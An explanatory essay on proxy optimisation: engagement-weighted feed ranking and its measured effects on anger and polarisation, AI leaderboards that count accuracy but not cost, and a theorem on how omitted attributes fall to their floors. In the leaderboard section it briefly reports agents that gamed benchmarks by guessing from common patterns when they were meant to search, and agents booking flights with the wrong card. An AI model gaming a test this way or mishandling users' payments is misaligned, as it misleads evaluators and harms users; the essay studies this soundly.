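For each post it might show, a platform's software estimates how likely the user is to respond in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The ranker multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

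score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(repost) + …

The choice of weights can decide which post ranks first. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) points out that Twitter, now X, gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.054, or about 0.15. A political insult with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29. The insult ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

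This sum doesn't record whether the post was true, whether the user was glad to see it, or whether it made them think worse of other people. These are omitted costs. If anger makes people reply, it raises the score, just as spending raised the invented school's score. Lost time can instead be a rewarded cost, because a ranker that gives weight to watching time counts an extra half hour as a gain, even for someone who had meant to go to bed.

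Platforms rank feeds by engagement because it keeps people coming back, as Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by Engagement*. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) give this figure in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

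The formula above is a simplification. In a Lawfare commentary, people who have worked at large platforms and studied them argue that engagement alone doesn't describe these systems. Cunningham and colleagues agree that a full ranker often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Some of these terms push down clickbait or untrustworthy sources, so an experiment that replaces the whole ranker removes those protections along with the engagement score.

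### What Twitter's ranker selected

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden showed in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that posts about the opposing political side attracted especially many comments and angry reactions. By then, Facebook had announced that it would give comments and reactions more weight to bring people closer together. But a correlation between hostility and engagement can't show how much hostility the ranker adds, because some people choose to follow angry accounts.

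Milli and colleagues addressed this by comparing two feeds for the same person. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread among chronological tweets.

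| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political only | −0.18 |

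Across all tweets, people said they wanted the engagement ranker's choices slightly more than those of a chronological feed, and the ranker's choices made them a little happier as well as angrier. But among political tweets, the ranker favoured angry ones that readers wanted less than the ones a chronological feed would have shown them.

The audit measured immediate reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether readers who felt worse about the other side after a tweet still felt that way the next day or at the next election. It may also understate the ranker's influence, because people often follow accounts the ranker has shown them, and those accounts' tweets then appear in the chronological feed too.

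Epstein and colleagues found a similar mismatch on X in September and October 2024. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranker amplified. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

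Replies may explain the mismatch. The posts that people liked or reposted tended to express values they shared, but this tendency was much weaker for the posts they replied to, and slightly reversed among Democrats. People often reply to argue, so a ranker that gives heavy weight to replies will show them more posts to argue with. The evidence for this loop is thin because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

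### Switching the ranking off

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing engagement ranking would make people less hostile. Working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they moved a random group of consenting users on these platforms to a feed with the newest posts first and followed them for three months during the 2020 American election. Time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

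The experiment found no detectable effect on political attitudes, including *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. But it did change what people saw. Guess and colleagues report that political content increased on both platforms, while uncivil content decreased on Facebook. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, probably because the ordinary rankers also contained terms that pushed such sources down.

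This is good evidence that moving one person to a chronological feed for three months has little effect on that person's politics. It is weaker evidence about engagement ranking, because the chronological feed reduced some harms and increased others, and their effects could have offset each other. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a more targeted test, a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together made audiences more polarized and increased their consumption of ideologically extreme material.

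### Switching the ranking on

Most people in the Facebook and Instagram experiment had spent years with a ranked feed. If that feed had changed whom they followed or what they believed, three months without it might not undo the change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed.

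Among those users, the ones who switched to the algorithm became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The group that started on the algorithm was about three times as large, so a shortage of data can't explain the lack of a detectable effect. Affective polarization didn't change in either direction.

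Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm promoted conservative activists, and users who had switched it on began to follow more of them. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps the accounts it led them to follow, so much of what they read stays the same.

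This is a plausible reason for the null result on Facebook and Instagram, but it doesn't prove that the same thing happened there. People who choose a chronological feed differ from those who keep the default, and may react differently to an algorithm. The experiment also tested X's whole ranker, including any preferences of its owner, rather than engagement ranking alone. And a political shift to the right isn't a cost the way anger or wasted time is, since some users would welcome it. Still, the finding shows that a ranker can have a lasting influence that an experiment would miss if it only turned the ranker off.

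All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, so they can't measure how the ranking affects what everybody else writes. If politicians and journalists have learned that insults reach more people, a person with a chronological feed still reads their insults. Simulations can change every feed at once. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), giving everyone a chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user and spread them more evenly among the accounts that users already retweeted. Engagement still rose in about a third of the simulated months. However, the simulated users could not discover new accounts, which is how the ranking affected users on X.

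### Pushing hostile posts down

Researchers can leave the ranker in place and change how it treats one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), using a browser extension that reordered the feed before the user saw it. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. The experiment had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with reordering during the last seven.

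People whose feeds had fewer flagged posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more flagged posts became 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but those effects were gone by the final survey. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted longer.

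The preprint reported no significant change in time on X or in the rates at which people liked and reposted what they saw. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version that *Science* published in 2025, found a small drop in engagement. According to ScienceBlog, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, although they engaged slightly more often with the posts they did see. The Decoder also describes the drop as slight.

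A small loss makes sense if hostility adds little to the score. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts got no more than milder political ones. On this evidence, a ranker might increase the number of hostile posts largely by showing more political posts overall. This explanation fits less well with the 2021 finding about posts on the opposing side, though the two studies defined hostile content differently.

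Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. They used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. One group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others had one of five alternatives:

- raising posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion
- raising those posts and also lowering insults and outrage
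- replacing political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value
- adding news from credible and politically varied sources.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades. The alternatives had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

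Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so a null result in a smaller experiment does not rule out an effect this small. The positive result is fragile, because only three of ten planned outcomes changed significantly and this one did so at the 5 per cent level. The experiment could also have underestimated the effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people read social media on their phones.

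Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform is on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other option beats on both score and cost. X may have been able to reduce hostility while gaining engagement. A platform in that position has no business reason to keep its ranking as it is, although more time on X isn't necessarily good for its users.

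Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news was one of two changes that clearly reduced polarization, but it also worsened reported experience the most. Raising constructive posts while lowering outrage reduced polarization by about as much, without significantly worsening users' experience. So reducing polarization can make a feed less pleasant, but how much depends on the method.

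### Adding what users say they want

A platform can also ask people about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?", train a model to predict their answers, and add the prediction to the sum as another term. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop at which five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. When Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent during a 15-day test. A later Facebook ranker that predicted dislikes reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

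Some changes of this kind lower engagement at first, but it later recovers. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse test by removing some quality terms, mainly those that penalised clickbait and pages full of advertisements. Users were more active after a month, with about 0.4 per cent more posts viewed, but less active after two years. A company that judges a new ranker on a two-week trial could therefore reject one that would serve its interests better. These results come from company statements and leaked documents, and platforms have little reason to publicise changes that lost them users permanently.

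Survey terms have practical limits too. Few people answer surveys, and one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predicted answers and the real ones. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, says the use of surveys in recommendation systems is far from widespread.

Even a score that perfectly measured what users want would leave out costs to other people. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged and choosing the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed included fewer posts from people the reader disagreed with. The pool was small, and Twitter's ranker had picked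 about half of it, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

One variant of the simulation ranked the less hostile tweet first when a reader wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

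## AI leaderboards that count only accuracy

An AI leaderboard ranks systems by their scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks such as programming problems. Many leaderboards have counted only accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right, and ignored the cost of running it. Developers can often raise accuracy by spending more, much as colleges could improve their U.S. News rankings. Two studies led by Princeton University researchers found that expensive AI systems were often no more accurate than cheap ones. The studies don't show that leaderboards made the systems expensive, and the closest experiments on that question had mixed results.

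### How developers can buy accuracy

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a developer can call it several times and keep the best result. This works especially well when a program can check the answers. Suppose each try at a task costs $1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, whatever happened on earlier tries. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is then

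1 − 0.8ⁿ

This comes to 20 per cent for one try, 67 per cent for five and 99 per cent for twenty. The twentieth try adds only 0.3 percentage points, but an accuracy-only leaderboard still counts it as a gain, like the hundredth unit of spending at the invented school.

In this example, a developer who stops at the first success would spend at most $5 on average, even with unlimited tries. The large bills come from hard tasks, where a single try almost never works. AlphaCode, which writes programs for coding competitions, solved almost none of its problems with one try, over 15 per cent with a thousand and over 30 per cent with a million, so the last doubling in accuracy took a thousand times as many tries.

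When no program can check the answers, the developer can run the model several times and submit the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60 per cent of the time, a vote among three independent tries is right 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote among 101 is almost always wrong. A model also tends to repeat its mistakes, so real votes help less than these figures suggest.

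Many of these repeated calls happen inside *agents*, programs that let a language model work in steps. A coding agent may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The developer pays for each call. Training can also make a single call more expensive by lengthening the model's answers.

### Plain retries against three published agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues gave the first full account of this problem in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They re-ran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests that an agent can run before it submits an answer, and a separate set of tests decides the score. LDB debugs its program step by step, Reflexion has the model write down why its last attempt failed before it tries again, and LATS searches through many alternative solutions.

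Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three much simpler strategies:

- *Retry* calls the same model up to five times, until a program passes the example tests.
- *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the setting that makes the model's answers more random.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones only when the tests fail.

The table gives averages over five runs. Every system in it used OpenAI's GPT-4 throughout, except escalation, which used GPT-4 only as a last resort.

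| System | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, called once | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB was the most accurate, but it cost more than twice as much as warming, and its lead over warming was far too small to be statistically significant. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. Warming was cheap because GPT-4 solved about nine in ten problems on the first call, so only the rest needed another try.

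Escalation did worse than a single call to GPT-4 because the cheap models sometimes wrote programs that passed the example tests but failed the tests used for scoring. The example tests are also a proxy, so a strategy that stops as soon as a program passes them will accept some wrong answers.

These results also raised doubts about whether planning, debugging and reflection had made coding agents more accurate, as many researchers believed. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared an agent using these methods with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval, so some of the agents' gains in accuracy may have come from calling the model more often. Planning, debugging and reflection might still help on problems harder than HumanEval's.

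### The Pareto frontier

Agents have a Pareto frontier too, with accuracy as the score. Suppose a company can choose among four agents:

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $1 |
| B | 60% | $5 |
| C | 80% | $7 |
| D | 75% | $9 |

Agent D is off the frontier because C is both cheaper and more accurate. B is off it too, even though A is less accurate than B and C is more expensive. The company could toss a coin for each task and send it to A or C. On average it would pay $4 per task and get 65 per cent right, which is cheaper and more accurate than using B.

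By changing the odds, the company can reach any point on the straight line between A and C, so the frontier can't dip below any such line. Mathematicians call the region under the frontier *convex*. The argument depends on averages, so it applies better to a company with thousands of small tasks than to someone with a single important one.

By the same reasoning, a single call to GPT-4 is not on the HumanEval frontier. It costs $1.93 and solves 89.6 per cent of the problems. For the same cost, sending about 76 per cent of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would solve about 91 per cent.

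### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Princeton group then built a leaderboard that records cost as well as accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total.

The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the frontier most often, in seven of the nine. Its low cost alone would not have put it there, because the frontier also included the option of running no agent, which costs nothing but solves no tasks. A cheap agent with very poor accuracy could lose to a mixture of a better agent and no agent.

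Some agents with similar accuracy differed greatly in cost. On a benchmark of tasks on live websites, one agent scored 42.3 per cent for $171 and another scored 40.0 per cent for $1,577. The website of Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard lists two agents that both scored 9.2 per cent on a benchmark of scientific programming, though one run cost $111.11 and the other $1.74.

The study also tested reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties, so accuracy may have fallen in fewer than half of the comparisons.

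Accuracy leaves out the harm an agent causes as well as the money it spends. Web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the agents' logs and found agents booking flights with the wrong card. If a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer, guessing can't lower an agent's score, and they also found agents that raised their accuracy on one benchmark by guessing from common patterns when they were supposed to search for the answer.

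The models in the study date from around 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Princeton has stopped adding models to the leaderboard and now concentrates on measuring how reliable agents are.

### What small benchmarks can detect

Two agents can look equally good on a benchmark because it is too small to detect a difference between them. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reanalysed the Princeton logs for seven of the benchmarks, comparing each agent on a frontier with the next more expensive one. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant in 27 of the 35 comparisons.

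When two agents are compared task by task, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails can distinguish them. If the agents are equally good, each of those tasks is like a coin toss. The same agent would win all of them about 6 per cent of the time if there were five, and about 3 per cent if there were six. To meet the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance, one agent therefore has to win at least six such tasks and lose none. On a benchmark with 48 tasks, that is a gap of 12.5 percentage points, and the required gap is larger when each agent wins some.

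On one 48-task coding benchmark, the most accurate agent cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34.16. Even that gap wasn't statistically significant. Srinivasan and Menzies stress that this doesn't make the two agents equal. A company might willingly pay five times as much for 14.6 points if the difference were real. On many of these benchmarks, the expensive agents may be better than the cheap ones without anyone being able to tell. This doesn't help the case for LATS, which scored below warming.

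### Whether scientific comparisons should count money

There is a reasonable case for leaving out price. Prices change, so a ranking that included them could change even if every model stayed the same. The price of OpenAI's o3 model, for example, has fallen by 80 per cent since its release. Prices also vary between providers, and a large company may be able to run a model more cheaply than a small one. A scientist testing whether a new design works may learn more by comparing models of equal size, or models trained with equal amounts of computing.

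Kapoor and colleagues accepted this argument in 2024 for researchers comparing models, but not for people choosing a system to use, who need to know what they will pay, including any drop in price. For agents, they argued that even researchers with no interest in money should control for cost, because otherwise simply retrying can look like progress. To deal with changing prices, they recommended publishing how many *tokens* (the short pieces of text that providers charge for) each system used, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

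Other stand-ins for cost can mislead. When Mistral released its Mixtral 8x22B model, it published a chart comparing models by their *active parameters*, the internal numbers a model uses for each token. By this measure, Mistral's earlier Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for the Mistral model. Kapoor and colleagues suspected that Mistral chose the measure because it made its models look good. If every developer chose a measure that way, buyers would learn very little from reported costs.

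Token counts have a similar weakness when people use them to compare different models. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars, because it used relatively few tokens but each was expensive.

A cost measured in dollars can also be wrong for a particular buyer. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, the model gets all the questions about a book at once. A system that looked up relevant passages cost half as much as one that read the whole book. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and a system that reads the whole book then has to process it again for each question. With questions asked one at a time, the system that looked up passages was about as accurate and more than 20 times cheaper.

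Even carefully kept cost records can be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the Princeton leaderboard's costs from its token logs and found that the typical figure was right, but one run listed at $489.29 should have been listed at about $41.76, apparently because the logs counted some stored text twice. Sixteen runs with o3 were listed at five times what they would cost at the later prices.

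### What leaderboards report in late 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. According to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, critics faulted the original benchmark because it didn't count or limit the computing a system used. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots each system's score against its cost per task.

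In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* listed a total cost beside every score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize tested the model with a standard setup, in which it could keep only its own notes, and with an adapter that also preserved its reasoning between requests.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With adapter |
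|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard setup, more effort raised the score and nearly halved the cost. Astra solved the games in fewer moves at higher effort, so it needed fewer calls. With the adapter, accuracy was close to 100 per cent at every setting shown, and more effort still saved money. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also became more accurate and more efficient when it could keep its reasoning. A developer who cared only about the score would have made the same changes, and the cost would still have fallen, as the teachers' ill health did at the invented school.

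Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also reports cost. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) described two Pareto frontiers, one for cost per task and one for the number of tokens a model writes. GPT-6.2 Sol scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra for about 15 per cent of the cost per task. The main ranking was still by score, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Buyers can therefore see the cost, but reporting it gives a developer who wants first place on the index no added reason to reduce it.

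ARC Prize's contests are stricter about cost and limit how much computing entrants may use. In one contest, the limit is $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize. Scores have still risen quickly. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 per cent in 2025 and 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

### Whether leaderboards made agents expensive

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues warned that evaluations without cost controls would encourage researchers to build extremely costly agents just to top a leaderboard. Neither Princeton study tested this prediction. Researchers could test it by comparing the cost of new agents before and after a leaderboard began to count cost. Researchers may also build an expensive agent to try out an idea, or because they expect it to do better on harder tasks.

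LATS cost an extra $132 without gaining any accuracy, so it is a poor example of buying accuracy. An accuracy-only leaderboard gave its developers no reason to notice the waste, but it didn't reward them for it either. LATS is therefore more like the overpriced blazer than the school that spent up to its ceiling. Warming is closer to the school, since it cost 27 per cent more than a single call and solved 3.6 percentage points more problems. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard offers some wider support for the idea that spending more can raise accuracy. Runs that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of its nine benchmarks, though those runs also differed in many other ways.

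Experiments that optimise the same agent with and without regard to cost provide better evidence. Kapoor and colleagues ran one in 2024 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used DSPy, a tool that improves an agent by choosing worked examples to include in its instructions, and then modified DSPy to look for both high accuracy and short examples. The costs below are for 100 questions.

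| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 43.6%, $0.10 | 44.8%, $0.19 |
| Optimised for accuracy | 49.5%, $0.38 | 61.7%, $0.64 |
| Optimised for both | 50.9%, $0.17 | 60.1%, $0.37 |

Optimising for accuracy alone made the agents three to four times as expensive to run. Optimising for both accuracy and cost cut the running cost by 53 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 41 per cent with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The joint optimisation cost a few dollars, which the savings covered after about 1,350 questions.

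Much of the extra cost came from a default setting in DSPy, which added up to eight examples to every prompt whether or not they were all needed. The experiment shows that a cost nobody measures can stay needlessly high, but it is weaker evidence of a Goodhart effect in which the search for accuracy kept pushing the cost up.

Qian, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models in *ParetoSaddler*. They kept the model fixed and had another AI system improve its *harness*, the instructions, tools and control program around it. When that system optimised only for quality, the cost per task rose from $1.17 to $1.24 on ClawMark, an office-work benchmark, but fell from $0.78 to $0.61 on GAIA2, another agent benchmark. The increase on ClawMark was smaller than the normal variation between repeated tests of the original harness, so it may be due to chance.

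Fixing an agent's failures can raise or lower its cost, depending on the failure. An agent that gives up early is cheap to run, so fixing the fault makes it do more work and cost more. An agent that takes unnecessary steps is expensive, and a fix can make it both better and cheaper.

When Qian and colleagues optimised for quality and cost together, they did better on both than when they optimised for quality alone. Quality reached 81.4 per cent at $1.01 per task on ClawMark, compared with 73.9 per cent at $1.24, and 62.9 per cent at $0.45 on GAIA2, compared with 57.3 per cent at $0.61. They attribute this partly to changes that a search for quality alone would have rejected. One change cut the cost by 17 per cent on a small batch of tasks but lowered quality by 1.3 points. On a larger set it improved both, and later versions of the agent built on it.

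## When leaving out one attribute makes the whole outcome worse

In the experiments on AI agents, optimising for quality alone sometimes raised the running cost and sometimes lowered it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the direction is certain. If all the things people care about draw on the same limited resources, enough pressure on a score that omits one of those things will push the omitted one as low as it can go. Whether people end up worse off overall also depends on where they started and how far the omitted one can fall.

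### The parts of the model

An *attribute* is a measurable feature of an outcome, and in this model more of it is always better. Reversing a cost's sign turns it into an attribute, so a school's expense becomes its cheapness. Each attribute has a lower bound, or floor.

A resource constraint limits how much of everything people can have at once. It is a formula that rises whenever any attribute rises, and its value cannot exceed a fixed limit. *True utility* measures how good the whole outcome is, and it also rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

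Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the party that chooses the proxy "the human" and the party that optimises it "the robot". They assume almost nothing about the robot except that it keeps pushing the proxy towards the highest value the constraint allows, so a school competing in a league table could also be the robot.

The invented school has two attributes, its score and its cheapness, which is the negative of its spending. A score of 70 requires spending at least 49, so a school that wastes nothing can raise one attribute only by lowering the other. Spending is capped at 100, so cheapness can't fall below −100. True utility is the sum of the two attributes, but the league table counts only the score.

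### Why the neglected attribute falls to its floor

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, the optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

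Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem replaces "often" with a condition. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a robot that optimises a social media feed for advertising revenue has settled on a final state, and the diversity of the content is still above its floor.
2. Lower diversity a little. The proxy has no term for diversity, so it stays the same, but the resource constraint now has some slack.
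3. Use the slack to raise revenue a little. If the increase is small enough, the constraint still holds.
4. The proxy is now higher than it was in the supposedly final state, so the robot had not finished.

The same argument applies to unmentioned attributes whenever any of them is above its floor, so the robot can stop only when they are all at their floors.

The second and third steps depend on the assumption that less of one attribute always makes room for more of another. That assumption is false for the school's overpriced blazer and its teachers' ill health, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

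In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that the paper depends heavily on its strict-increase assumptions and that a hasty reader might think the results are deeper than they are. The objection is fair, because the theorem follows in a few lines once every attribute competes for the same resources. Anyone who applies it to a real case therefore has to show that the attributes do compete. The evidence that they do is stronger for college rankings than for hostile posts on social media.

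The trade-off also begins only when there is no waste left to cut. Some of the AI agents in the last section could still become cheaper and more accurate at once, but after their waste is gone, further gains in accuracy may require more spending.

### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform whose true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality.

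Suppose that every floor is at zero and that the feed starts with 3 units each of revenue and quality and 5 units each of diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 68, so there is room to grow. If the platform uses that room first and raises its two chosen attributes equally, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
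|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the platform raises the proxy without reducing diversity or well-being, and utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value the constraint allows. After that, every gain in the proxy reduces the other two attributes. The trade is one for one at the best state, so the first small gains do very little harm. Once revenue and quality reach 7, another small gain reduces diversity and well-being by seven times as much. The last 0.14 points of the proxy reduce true utility by nearly 1.9.

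The early improvement makes the proxy look trustworthy, as it did at the invented school, but the model's result doesn't depend on it. A robot could cut diversity from the first day and still reach the same final state.

If the proxy is the plain sum of one, two or three attributes, the feed ends with a utility of 10, 14.1 or 17.3. So a platform that starts at 16 and leaves out only well-being rises to 17.3 out of a possible 20, even though well-being falls to zero.

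### How low the outcome can go

With every floor at zero, the feed can lose only a limited amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns lower floors. For any level of utility, however terrible, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below it, if a certain condition holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true for every incomplete proxy and every route the robot might take. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy has a route that avoids this outcome.

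The condition is *compactness*. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the floors, and have at least that much utility must be compact. This means the set includes its own edges and doesn't extend forever in any direction. In practice, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can bring this about, because a trade between two attributes that is worthwhile at first later becomes a poor one.

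The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example with two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True utility is *x* + *y*, and the resource constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness uses up twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, beauty falls to its floor, and the outcome depends on where the floor is:

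| Floor of beauty | Final happiness | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

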